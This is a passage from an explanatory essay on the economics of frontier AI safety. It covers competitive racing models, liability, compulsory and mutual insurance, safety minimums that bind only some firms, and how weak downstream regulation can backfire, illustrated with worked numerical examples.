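When more than three firms compete in the example, they all race even though each would be better off if nobody built AGI. If one of four firms dropped out, it would expect to lose 0.27, because the other three would still create a 27% risk of catastrophe. If it stayed in, it would expect to lose only 0.09. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size of this kind, above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. The number three is specific to the example, where the threshold is 2 + W/D. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor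 speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different kind of model, and calls the range of conditions in which firms invest at full speed despite an expected loss the "suicide region". Both results could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. A simpler explanation is that these executives think the expected value is positive, and we can't tell from the models which explanation is true.

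Theory also doesn't settle whether every extra rival increases the danger. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) analyses an earlier model in which the danger arises once there are two competitors, but further competitors reduce recklessness. Going from one developer to two is dangerous in both models. The effect of adding a fifth depends on details that nobody has measured.

### Computing power, mergers and a public competitor

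In the example so far, the risk does not depend on how many resources the firms have. It does if they discount the future and a firm's speed determines its monthly chance of a breakthrough. When resources are very scarce, AGI is so distant that rivals hardly matter, and each firm puts 25% of its resources into speed regardless of how many firms there are. As resources grow, this share moves towards the figure in the table. Giving each firm more resources therefore lowers the risk from 25% towards 20% when there are two firms, makes no difference when there are three, and raises it towards 27% when there are four.

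A firm compares winning now with what it can expect from the rest of the race. When there are two firms, each expects to gain from the rest of the race, and more resources bring that gain nearer, so both are more willing to be careful. With four firms, each expects to lose from the rest of the race. More resources then bring the loss nearer, which makes each firm more eager to win before another causes a disaster.

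Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same reversal at their critical market size. In their model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, so a limit on computing power would always delay it. In an industry with few firms, the limit could also make AGI more dangerous when it came, because firms would cut safety along with speed. With many firms, AGI would come later and be safer. Dziuda suggests reducing the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

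In the example, merging four firms into two lowers the risk from 27% to 20%, but the calculation leaves out higher prices and the power that two companies would hold over everyone else.

A firm can sometimes gain by committing itself to caution, because its rivals then feel less pressure. If one of the four firms irrevocably promised to put only 23% into speed, the others would slow down a little, and its expected payoff would improve from −0.091 to −0.087. A promise of 10% would lower the overall risk further, to 24%, but the firm's own payoff would fall to −0.13 while its rivals gained. Anthropic's old pledge to pause, which did not last, was a large promise of this sort.

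Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see merit in a government-backed developer that puts safety ahead of speed. It could win the race, and private firms might respond by being more careful. But the effect can be small. If a public firm with the same resources as each of the four private firms joined them and put 10% into speed, it would win only 8% of the time. The private firms would hardly change their behaviour, and the risk would fall from 27% to 26%. Turning one of the four into a public firm instead would lower the risk to 24%, because it would also leave one fewer private firm in the race.

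### How much of the rush comes from the prize

Labs racing each other hurry because they discount the future, ignore some of the harm to others, and want to be first. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much each reason contributes.

In Gan's model, three labs go through a "takeoff period". It begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and customers get the rest. Lab n's payoff is

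Uₙ = exp(−H) · exp(−rTₙ) · (B + pₙΠ)

H is the danger that builds up across the industry, so exp(−H) is the chance that no catastrophe happens. Tₙ is the month in which the lab finishes, and r is its monthly discount rate. The lab keeps a business worth B if no catastrophe happens and wins an extra prize Π with probability pₙ, which is higher the earlier it finishes relative to other labs.

Delay gives safety research more time, and a lab accepts another month of it only if H falls by enough. Gan calls the required fall a hurdle. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would set the hurdle at r, because when everyone slows together nobody's chance of the prize changes. For a racing lab it is

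Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much an early finish improves a lab's odds and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

| Part of the racing lab's hurdle | Formula | Percentage points a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Harm to the other labs | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest for first place | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5 |

The total is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under the common rule. Racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research, compared with 0.06% under the common rule. They finish in 18 months rather than 69, and face a 75% chance of catastrophe rather than 6%.

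The contest's share of this difference in risk depends on the order in which Gan removes the two distortions. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction achieved by the common rule. If labs first count all the harm their research does to the industry, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of that reduction. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the average falls to 44%, and ignoring harm to the other labs becomes the larger cause.

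The prize probably does matter a great deal, but Gan did not measure the 7.5. He chose that value of κ so that racing labs would spend 50% on research, which means the contest accounts for whatever part of that spending discounting and harm to other labs can't explain. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ produces that behaviour. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The common rule amounts to stopping capability research almost completely for years. If it could delay completion by at most 12 months, it would lower the risk only to 47%.

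Gan also tests a requirement to spend more on safety. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the risk from 75% to 54%, but the labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers. Real labs would resist this because they depend on revenue from customers, but the model's payoff excludes revenue during the takeoff period. The White House accord of September 2026 does not slow the race in the model, because it does not limit the share each lab spends on research. Its audits could lower the risk by increasing safety work.

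The same safety minimum might slow one developer and not another, depending on what each gives up to meet it. In the race that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe, a dollar spent on safety is a dollar not spent on speed, so a safety minimum also slows the developer. But Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that one regulated lab could lower the risk from 75% to 51% by taking computing power only from customers, mostly early on, without delaying any new capability.

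### Waiting for a rival to go first

Rivalry can also make firms release too slowly. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release an AI system now or wait one period. Releasing a system reveals whether it is safe. A firm that waits can run its own tests, which may miss a fault, and can also watch what happens to its rival. If the two systems are alike because they build on similar methods, the firm can learn a lot from its rival's experience. The disadvantage of waiting is that the first firm to release keeps most of the market.

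To illustrate the set-up with invented numbers, suppose the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 20% chance that they are unsafe. If they are safe, the whole market yields a profit of 1 per period. A firm that goes first alone later keeps 70% of the market, and the firms care equally about both periods.

Suppose first that tests are perfect and an unsafe release costs the industry 4.5. If both firms wait, each expects a payoff of 0.40. But a firm that releases early while its rival waits expects 0.46, and the rival then does better by releasing early too. Both therefore release early, and each expects only 0.35. Choi and colleagues call this outcome a race to the bottom.

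Now suppose that tests are useless and an unsafe release costs 7. If both firms released early, each would expect to gain 0.10. But if only one released early, it would expect to lose 0.04, while the other would expect to gain 0.24 by waiting to see the result. So neither firm releases anything, although both would expect to profit from releasing together.

In the full model, as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the industry moves from racing to waiting, and finally to a point where even cooperating firms would hold back. A race is more likely when the firms' systems are very similar, because each firm expects that if its own system is safe, its competitor's will be too. The model can also have two stable outcomes, one in which both firms wait and one in which both rush because each fears missing out.

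The waiting firms are too slow only when judged by their joint profits. Choi and colleagues find that when the possible harm to society is large, it is usually best for neither firm to release early, so the firms' delay may benefit society. Their model also separates the effect of competition from the effect of a firm ignoring harm and benefits to others. If the harm to society is Z and consumers gain C dollars for every dollar of profit, a single firm releases at the socially best time when its liability is Z/(1 + C), because the harm and the benefits it ignores cancel out. With two firms, even this liability may not prevent a race.

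### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race. They recruited 471 people online, paired them as rival companies and used 338 in their main analysis. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, which tied players split.

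A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time had half that chance. Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units. Two who always chose Unsafe could each expect about 61 units in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

People often chose Unsafe even in the 90% group. The experiment detected no difference between this group and the 60% group, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the 90% group would choose Unsafe less often. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, did choose Unsafe more often.

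The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players had about twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. This effect was weaker in the preregistered analysis and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The experiment is decent evidence that people copy an opponent's risky choices, but weak evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often after a round in which both had played Safe, but this was significant only when the analysis also accounted for first-round choices (p = 0.048, against 0.113 otherwise). After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, players who were behind were estimated to choose Unsafe less often. Every group had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been safer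 without one.

### Rules that bind every racer, or only some

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange.

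The invented race shows why a firm might want a law that restrains it. If a rule caps the share that each of the four firms spends on speed at 10%, each firm's expected payoff rises from −0.09 to 0.13, yet no firm would choose 10% on its own. The rule makes each firm spend on safety what it would gladly have spent if the others had done the same. In the first worked example, by contrast, a requirement set at the social optimum raised the firm's costs, so a firm that cared only about profit would have opposed it.

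The firms would not keep to the cap voluntarily. If three obeyed, the fourth could raise its payoff from 0.13 to 0.18 by putting 20% into speed. The cap they would agree on may also differ from the social optimum, because the firms would count only their own losses from a catastrophe.

Bueno de Mesquita argues that calls for industry-wide rules are therefore not necessarily public-spirited. Another, less flattering commercial motive is to reduce competition. In the example, a firm gains more from losing two of its three rivals, which raises its payoff to 0.20, than from the cap. A licence that only large developers could afford might remove rivals in this way, and a company's public call for regulation doesn't reveal which benefit it wants.

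Fudenberg and Koh show that firms may need help observing each other as much as they need help with the limit itself. In their model, two firms advance until they decide to stop for good, and the danger ends only when both have stopped. Once the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if the other does. If each sees immediately that the other has stopped, they don't race forever. If each learns of it only after a delay, they can race forever, and if each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster inspection mostly helps, but it also means a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

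A law may apply to only some of the competing firms. The table shows the hypothetical race when the 10% cap binds some of the four firms and the others respond freely.

| Firms under the cap | Speed share of the others | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff under the cap | Payoff of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% | – | −0.09 |
| 1 | 25% | 24% | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 23% | 19% | −0.06 | 0.08 |
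| 3 | 20% | 14% | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 4 | – | 10% | 0.13 | – |

The uncapped firms slow down too, because slower rivals are less of a threat. When the rule binds three firms, for example, the fourth raises its voluntary safety share from 73% to 80%, an effect called crowding in. Even when the cap covers only two firms, those two are better off than with no rule. But an uncapped firm always does better than a capped one, so each firm has a reason to support the rule and lobby for its own exemption.

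In Gan's model, when one of three labs slows to the pace a common rule would set, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. But if the prize is small compared with the business each lab keeps anyway, rivals respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

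Exemptions are more worrying in Polborn's earlier model, because the most reckless player alone determines which levels of danger can persist. If real races work that way, a national law that bound every domestic developer but not a more reckless foreign one would do little to slow the race.

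## Liability and compulsory insurance: rules that change what a firm chooses to spend

A liability rule lets a firm choose its safety spending but makes an accident cost it more. Suppose a court could impose strict liability, making the invented firm from the worked example pay for all $1,000bn of harm that an accident causes, however careful the firm had been. The firm would then minimise its safety spending plus the whole expected harm, which is the total cost to society. It would raise its spending from $0.32bn to the social optimum of $0.78bn.

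Under liability, a court only has to find out, after an accident, how much harm it caused. Nobody in government has to know how likely an accident is or how much safety costs. A fine fixed in advance also gives the firm more to lose from an accident, but lawmakers have to guess how large it should be.

### The most a firm can lose

Liability does not make a firm account for harm beyond what it can pay. In *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, Baker (2026) imagines an AI company worth $800bn and an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $5tn of damage. The expected loss to society is $500m. Baker assumes the company would be bankrupt after losing $400bn, because much of its value is goodwill. Any larger claim would cost it the same, so its own expected loss is only $40m.

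Baker then uses a curve like the one in the worked example, on which every $20m of safety spending cuts the risk tenfold. The company spends $13.3m, but the social optimum is $35.2m. The expected harm to society is about $109m at the company's level of spending and $8.7m at the optimum. The company bears less than a tenth of the harm but spends more than a third of the optimal amount, because the first dollars remove most of the risk.

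The $40m expected loss is probably too low. If a $400bn claim bankrupts the company, its owners lose their whole stake, worth $800bn. Their expected loss is then $80m, and the company would spend $19.3m on safety, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

### Escaping suit and misjudging the danger

Shavell combines limited assets with the chance that victims never sue. A firm that would cause harm h, owns y and faces a probability q of being sued chooses x to minimise

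x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

A 50% chance of being sued has the same effect as halving the damages. If the invented firm could pay the full $1,000bn but expected a 50% chance of being sued, it would spend $0.64bn instead of $0.78bn. A court could correct for this by doubling the damages when a case succeeds, but only if the firm could pay them. If the firm had only $100bn to lose and the same chance of being sued, it would spend $0.18bn.

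Victims may not sue if they can't trace the harm, if it appears many years later, or if each of them loses too little to justify the cost of a lawsuit. Shavell gives the example of a lung cancer that might come from a workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes. Harm from AI could be just as hard to trace when several companies' systems interact. Money also can't fully compensate someone who has died, and in the extreme case of human extinction, no one would be left to bring a lawsuit. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that when compensation is partial and potential victims can affect their own exposure, the best policy may combine lawsuits with safety standards.

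Liability also does little to raise safety spending by a firm that underestimates the risk. Taxes on harm have a related problem when only the developer knows its own beliefs about the danger.

### Combining liability with a minimum

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. For AI, the first consideration probably favours liability, because developers know their own systems best. Running costs also favour liability, since courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to check every developer. But for a catastrophe, doubts about whether the developer could pay and whether victims would sue seem much more important, and they favour regulation.

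The numerical example in Shavell's model, where the best standard fell from $86.12 to $70 once strong liability was added, can also be used to compare what each policy costs. A party that spends x dollars on care has an accident with probability exp(−0.1x). The $86.12 standard suits the average party, which would cause $55,000 of harm if it had an accident, so it makes less dangerous parties spend too much and lets more dangerous ones spend too little.

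Under liability alone, everyone takes too little care, though more dangerous parties take more, at least until the harm exceeds their assets. Adding a low standard to liability raises care among the least dangerous parties without the unnecessary expense of $86.12.

The table applies Shavell's formulas to his three combinations of assets and chance of suit. If every party took the right level of care for its own circumstances, care and expected harm together would cost $94.62 per party. The middle three columns show how much each policy adds to that cost.

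| Assets and chance of suit | Liability alone | Standard alone | Both | Best standard when both apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000, 90% | $0.11 | $1.51 | $0.11 | $70, binding below about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000, 65% | $1.56 | $1.51 | $1.42 | $76, binding below about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000, 50% | $4.83 | $1.51 | $1.51 | $86.12, binding everyone |

The standard adds almost nothing when liability is strong and provides all of the benefit when liability is weak. In the middle case, each works nearly as well as the other when used alone, though Shavell puts liability ahead, and using both is slightly better than using either one.

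A regulator who doesn't know how strong liability is should worry more about setting the standard too low than too high. A $70 standard where liability is weak costs $3.04 more per party than the best standard, while an $86.12 standard where liability is strong costs only $1.07 more.

The argument for a low minimum doesn't apply to the worst AI accidents. Suppose every developer could cause more harm than it could pay for, as Baker's company could. In Shavell's model, liability would then never lead any of them to exceed the best minimum, so the minimum should be as high as if liability didn't exist. A lower minimum makes more sense for accidents that at least some developers could pay for.

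The best minimum standard also depends on what firms believe about the harm. In an extension of the model, the harm includes an extra $0, $10,000 or $20,000. Only the regulator knows which, and the parties assume the average of $10,000. With strong liability, the best standard is $70 if they are right. It rises to $81 if the true figure is $20,000, because the parties are underestimating the danger. If the true figure is $0, the best standard is zero, because the parties are already taking more than enough care.

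Shavell's result also requires that a firm which meets the minimum can still be sued. If meeting it gave immunity, firms with a lot at stake would have less reason to do more.

### When courts are unpredictable

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if a court decides that it took too little care. In Kolstad and colleagues' model of this rule, uncertainty about what courts will demand can make a firm spend too much or too little.

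Extra care reduces both the harm a firm may have to pay for and the chance that a court will find the firm negligent. If courts are fairly predictable, a little extra care greatly improves the firm's chance of winning, so it overspends. If courts are very unpredictable, extra care hardly affects the verdict, and the firm has a reasonable chance of paying nothing even if it spends less, so it underspends.

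Suppose the invented firm can pay the full $1,000bn and thinks the court's standard is equally likely to be anywhere within $0.1bn of the social optimum of $0.78bn. It then spends $0.83bn, which is above the optimum. If the range is $0.4bn either way, it spends $0.74bn, which is below it.

In the second case, a legal minimum of $0.58bn would raise the firm's spending to exactly $0.78bn. The firm would expect no court to accept less than the minimum, so it would expect courts to be stricter on average and spend well above the minimum. In the first case, any minimum high enough to change the firm's expectations would make it overspend even more.

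Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how a firm revises its expectations about courts. If a minimum of $0.58bn did not change those expectations, the firm would still spend $0.74bn, and the best minimum would equal the social optimum. Writing in the 1980s, they gave genetic engineering as their example of a technology with unpredictable legal standards. AI is probably in a similar position now, which suggests that a minimum would help more than it would hurt.

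### What compulsory insurance can fix

A firm that couldn't pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against one, because it would never pay most of the damages. Compulsory insurance makes it pay for some of that harm in advance, through its premiums. If the premium falls when the firm takes more care, the firm has a reason to prevent losses it could never have paid for itself.

Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover a single company for no more than about $20bn. The table uses the curve from the worked example to show the effect of that much cover, counting only damages and assuming that victims always sue.

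| Developer's assets and size of accident | Accident probability without insurance | With a fixed premium | With a premium that reflects care |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn, $1,000bn accident | 1% | 1% | 0.67% |
| $100bn, $1,000bn accident | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.17% |
| $100bn, $30bn accident | 0.67% | 1% | 0.67% |

Without insurance, the first developer spends nothing on safety. Insurance with a premium that depends on how much care the developer takes adds $20bn to what it stands to lose, which makes $0.08bn of safety spending worthwhile. The same insurance makes less difference to the second developer, which already has more to lose.

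In the last row, insurance with a fixed premium makes an accident more likely. The developer could have paid the $30bn itself, but the insurer now pays $20bn of it and charges the same however careful the developer is, so the developer takes less care. Economists call this moral hazard. It doesn't appear in the first two rows because the developer would go bankrupt with or without the insurance. This supports Trout's view that an insurance mandate should concentrate on catastrophes. He adds that customers already put pressure on developers over ordinary product failures, and that an insurance market for these failures is emerging without a mandate.

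The US terrorism insurance programme shows how government backing for private insurers can go wrong. It charges essentially flat rates and collects them only after an attack. Trout cites evidence that it produced more moral hazard among insurers than similar programmes did in other developed countries.

Trout concluded that limited assets were not the main problem for AI developers, though he had initially expected them to be. In 2025, a sudden $20bn bill would probably have bankrupted start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere, but not Google or Microsoft. He thought Anthropic, then worth about $60bn, might survive by raising more money. Anthropic has since been valued at $800bn, the figure used in Baker's example, so a $20bn bill now looks much less threatening to it.

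This conclusion depends on the $20bn figure. For Baker's $5tn event, limited assets are still a very serious problem, and commercial insurance can't solve it, because adding $20bn to a $400bn stake only raises the company's expected loss from $40m to $42m.

Trout expects insurance to do more to correct bad judgement. Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident, and managers who stay only a few years may neglect disasters that are likely to happen after they leave. A premium turns a remote loss into a regular bill. Insurers also have more practice assessing rare events. European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% confidence, which amounts to failing once in 200 years. But this experience and regulation may help little with AI, because an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance could fall outside that test, and insurers have no record of AI catastrophes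 on which to base premiums.

### When insurers demand precautions

Even if premiums are accurately priced, a developer racing its competitors will still choose speed when it expects to gain more from speed than it would save on premiums. The insurer can do more by refusing cover unless the developer takes certain precautions. It can also inspect the developer, make the developer bear the first part of any loss, or refuse to pay if the developer broke the terms of the policy.

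An insurer has little reason to care which developer wins the race. It wants to avoid claims, so it may insist on precautions that developers would otherwise skip. If the law requires developers to have insurance to operate, the insurer's conditions become a safety minimum set by a private company. That minimum might replace what a developer was already doing, as a government minimum can, or it might force the developer to do more.

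Insurers can be poor regulators, though. Trout reports cases in which they underpriced risk to win business, accepted box-checking as proof of care, or encouraged customers to hide information that might be used against them in court. Competition also makes strict conditions harder to maintain, because a developer can look for a more lenient insurer.

Most existing policies give insurers little reason to study AI catastrophes. According to Trout, they exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and critical infrastructure failures, and they limit the payout for each claim.

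### A mutual insurer and shared research

Trout prefers a single specialised insurer for the major developers, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. He would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover, because a developer could otherwise satisfy the law by paying premiums to its own subsidiary.

A mutual might fund safety research that no single developer would pay for, because its members would share both the cost and the benefit. In the earlier example of five firms that can freely copy one another's research, none had a reason to spend more once their combined total reached $0.32bn. A mutual minimising all five members' losses would spend $0.64bn, still below the social optimum of $1.10bn because the members would ignore harm to everyone else.

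An ordinary insurer has less reason to fund such research. If it covered each of the five firms for $20bn, it would have $100bn at stake, which justifies only $0.32bn of research. Because the firms could copy the results, the insurer's spending might replace theirs rather than add to it.

Car insurers fund a joint institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes and develops safer designs, but Trout describes such cooperation as the exception. He expects an AI mutual to support work on its members' existing products, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and ways of controlling untrustworthy AI agents. Research into completely different ways of building AI would still need public money.

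The closest precedent is American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators created a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. An operator must belong to the institute to buy a policy from the mutual, and the institute's inspections affect the operator's premium. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of an industry regulating itself.

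Before the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators had liability insurance from a conventional insurer. Since 1975, the law had also required them to share the cost of a very large accident at any plant, but they would pay only after it happened. Despite both arrangements, they did not set up a mutual insurer or an effective system of self-regulation until Three Mile Island had damaged the whole industry.

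The nuclear case is limited evidence that mutuals work better than ordinary insurers, because the accident also gave operators a strong new reason to be careful and a federal regulator could revoke their licences. In one case, the institute leaked damaging information to that regulator to force out a plant owner's senior executives. An AI mutual without a regulator behind it would have less power over a member that ignored its advice, particularly one that thought it was about to win the race.

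## A safety minimum imposed only on firms that adapt AI models

The single firm in the worked example ignored any minimum below its private optimum. When a product passes through two firms, a minimum this low can make the product less safe than it would be with no rule.

Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari prove this for a simple game in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (preprint March 2025, published in *PNAS* July 2026). In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, published by Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude to build software for summarising doctors' notes. The model's developer pays for general safeguards and testing, and the software company pays for clinical validation, human review and error monitoring. If the law holds only the software company to a safety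 standard, the developer may do less itself because it knows its customer must meet the standard anyway. Economists call this free-riding. Laufer compares it to a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers.

### The game

The regulator moves first and announces any minimums. The developer then builds a model with safety level β₀. The downstream firm can raise this to a higher level β₁ for its own market, but it can't lower it. Customers pay r for each unit of safety in the finished product, and the developer receives a fraction δ of that revenue. The payoffs are

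Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Downstream firm: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety work is for each firm. Costs rise with the square of the work done, so each extra unit of safety costs a firm more than the last. Either firm can pull out, which leaves both with nothing.

In the March 2025 preprint, the firms bargain over δ after they learn the rule and before they do any work. The June 2025 version and the *PNAS* article fix δ in advance and treat bargaining as a separate test. The example starts with a fixed share because it is easier to follow.

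As an invented example in arbitrary units, suppose r = 1, c₀ and c₁ are both 0.25, and the firms split the revenue equally. The downstream firm earns 0.5 for each unit of safety it adds. Its first small improvements cost almost nothing, but after 1 unit, further work costs more than 0.5 per unit, so it stops. It adds 1 unit whatever the developer has done. The developer faces the same costs and gets the same share of revenue, so it also adds 1. Total safety is 2, and each firm earns 1 in revenue, spends 0.25 and keeps 0.75.

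Suppose the law requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 1.6 and makes only the downstream firm responsible. The product already exceeds this, with a level of 2. But if the developer contributes nothing, the downstream firm must supply all 1.6 units or leave the market, and it stays because it can still make a small profit. The developer loses 0.20 in revenue but saves 0.25 in costs, so its payoff rises from 0.75 to 0.80. The downstream firm's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.16, and safety drops to 1.6.

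When the downstream firm is only just complying, each unit of safety the developer adds is one less that the downstream firm needs to add. The product's safety level would still be 1.6 and the developer's revenue would be the same, so the developer stops its safety work completely.

| Upstream minimum | Downstream minimum | Developer adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Downstream firm's payoff |
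|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| None | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| None | 2.4 | 0.21 | 2.19 | 2.4 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 1.2 | None | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A downstream minimum between 1.5 and 2 lowers safety in this example. Below 1.5, the developer doesn't free-ride, because it would lose more revenue than it would save. At 2 or above, safety can't fall, because any product that complies is at least as safe as before. "Weak" in the paper's title refers to a minimum at or below the level the firms would have reached anyway.

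Under the 1.6 minimum, total safety spending rises from 0.50 to 0.64, although the product is less safe. Spending rises because one firm now does all the safety work, which two firms used to share, and its last units of safety are expensive.

A strict downstream minimum raises safety, but the developer still contributes very little. When the minimum is 2.4, the developer adds only 0.21, just enough to keep the downstream firm in business, and collects all the profit. A downstream firm with any fixed costs would close. The developer's payoff would be highest, at 1.69, with a downstream minimum of 4.5, so it could lobby for tough rules on its customers purely for profit.

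### Minimums that benefit both firms

Without any rule, the two firms produce less safety than they would choose together, because each pays the full cost of its own work but keeps only half of the revenue that work brings in. A single company doing both jobs would put 2 units into each, for a safety level of 4, and would earn 2, compared with the 1.5 the separate firms earn combined. The gap to the social optimum would be larger still, because the model leaves out harm to outsiders.

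The firms can't close the gap with promises. Suppose each promises to contribute 1.2 units. Once the developer has contributed its 1.2, the downstream firm gets a payoff of 0.84 if it does the same and 0.85 if it contributes only its usual 1 unit. It therefore breaks its promise, which leaves the developer with 0.74, slightly less than it would have had without the deal.

Minimums of 1.2 for the model and 2.4 for the finished product solve the problem by raising safety to 2.4 and each firm's payoff to 0.84. Laufer and colleagues call such regulation a commitment device, because each firm can spend more on safety knowing that the other must too. The two firms spend a total of 0.72 to reach 2.4 this way, compared with 1.21 when only the downstream firm is regulated.

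An upstream minimum alone can't backfire in this model, because the downstream firm adds its 1 unit regardless. It also protects against a badly chosen downstream minimum. If the developer must contribute at least 0.5, the range of harmful downstream minimums shrinks from 1.5–2 to about 1.63–2. If it must contribute at least 1, which it would have done anyway, the harmful range disappears.

### The general results

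The March 2025 preprint proves two theorems about the safety-only game. The first shows that a minimum imposed only on the downstream firm can make the product less safe. As long as each firm gets some of the revenue, there is always a minimum below the unregulated safety level that has this effect.

The proof considers a minimum only slightly below the unregulated level. By letting safety fall to the minimum, the developer gives up almost no revenue, but it saves a substantial part of its costs. In the simplest case, where the developer can stop work entirely without driving the downstream firm out, the harmful range has a width of

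δr/(4c₀)

In the example this is 0.5. The range of harmful minimums is usually wider when the developer gets more of the revenue, because it was contributing more to begin with and has more to cut. The range runs from 1.8 to 2 when the developer's share is 20%, and from about 1.2 to 2 when it is 80%.

Under the second theorem, both firms gain if a regulator sets the upstream minimum a small enough amount ε above what the developer would have contributed, and the downstream minimum 2ε above the unregulated safety level. The minimums of 1.2 and 2.4 correspond to ε = 0.2. In the example, any ε below 2 makes both firms better off, and they gain most when ε is 1.

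These are existence results. The first theorem proves that a harmful minimum exists for every such pair of firms, but not that a real legislature is likely to choose one. In the example, a downstream minimum picked at random between 0 and 4 would lower safety one time in eight, leave it unchanged three times in eight and raise it half the time.

### Renegotiating the revenue share

The downstream firm loses most of its profit under the 1.6 minimum, so it has good reason to ask for a better deal. The minimum does no harm if the firms can choose the revenue split after they hear the rule, and choose the one that maximizes their combined payoff. They then give the developer slightly under 40% of the revenue. At exactly 40%, the developer would gain nothing by free-riding, because it would save the 0.16 cost of contributing 0.8 units but lose 0.16 in revenue. Below 40%, free-riding would leave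 it worse off, so it contributes and safety stays at 2.

The same kind of bargain only narrows the harmful range in the example, from 1.5–2 to about 1.76–2. Closer to 2, the developer's share would have to be so small that the firms prefer to accept free-riding.

The preprint works through one such case by hand. Safety work costs four times as much as in the example here, so the unregulated safety level is 0.5, and the downstream minimum is 0.49. With the minimum in place, the firms raise the developer's share from 50% to about 88% and the downstream firm just breaks even. The rule backfires slightly, lowering safety by 0.01.

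Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games, varying the revenue share and both minimums. They tried bargains that maximised the sum of the two payoffs, their product, or the smaller of the two. Under each kind of bargain, at least one pair of minimums lowered safety. The harmful pairs fell within a narrow range and did modest damage, while pairs that benefited both firms were more common.

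### When customers also pay for performance

In the fuller version of the game, each firm also invests in performance, which means how well the product does its job. Customers pay for both. A firm that adds P units of performance and S units of safety pays

aP² + 2kPS + bS²

Here a and b measure the cost of each kind of work, and k measures how the two kinds of work interact. Doing both together costs less than doing them separately if k is negative, and more if k is positive.

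The theorem in the *PNAS* article says that a weak downstream minimum can lower safety whenever, for both firms,

k < min(√(ab), a·r_S/r_P, b·r_P/r_S)

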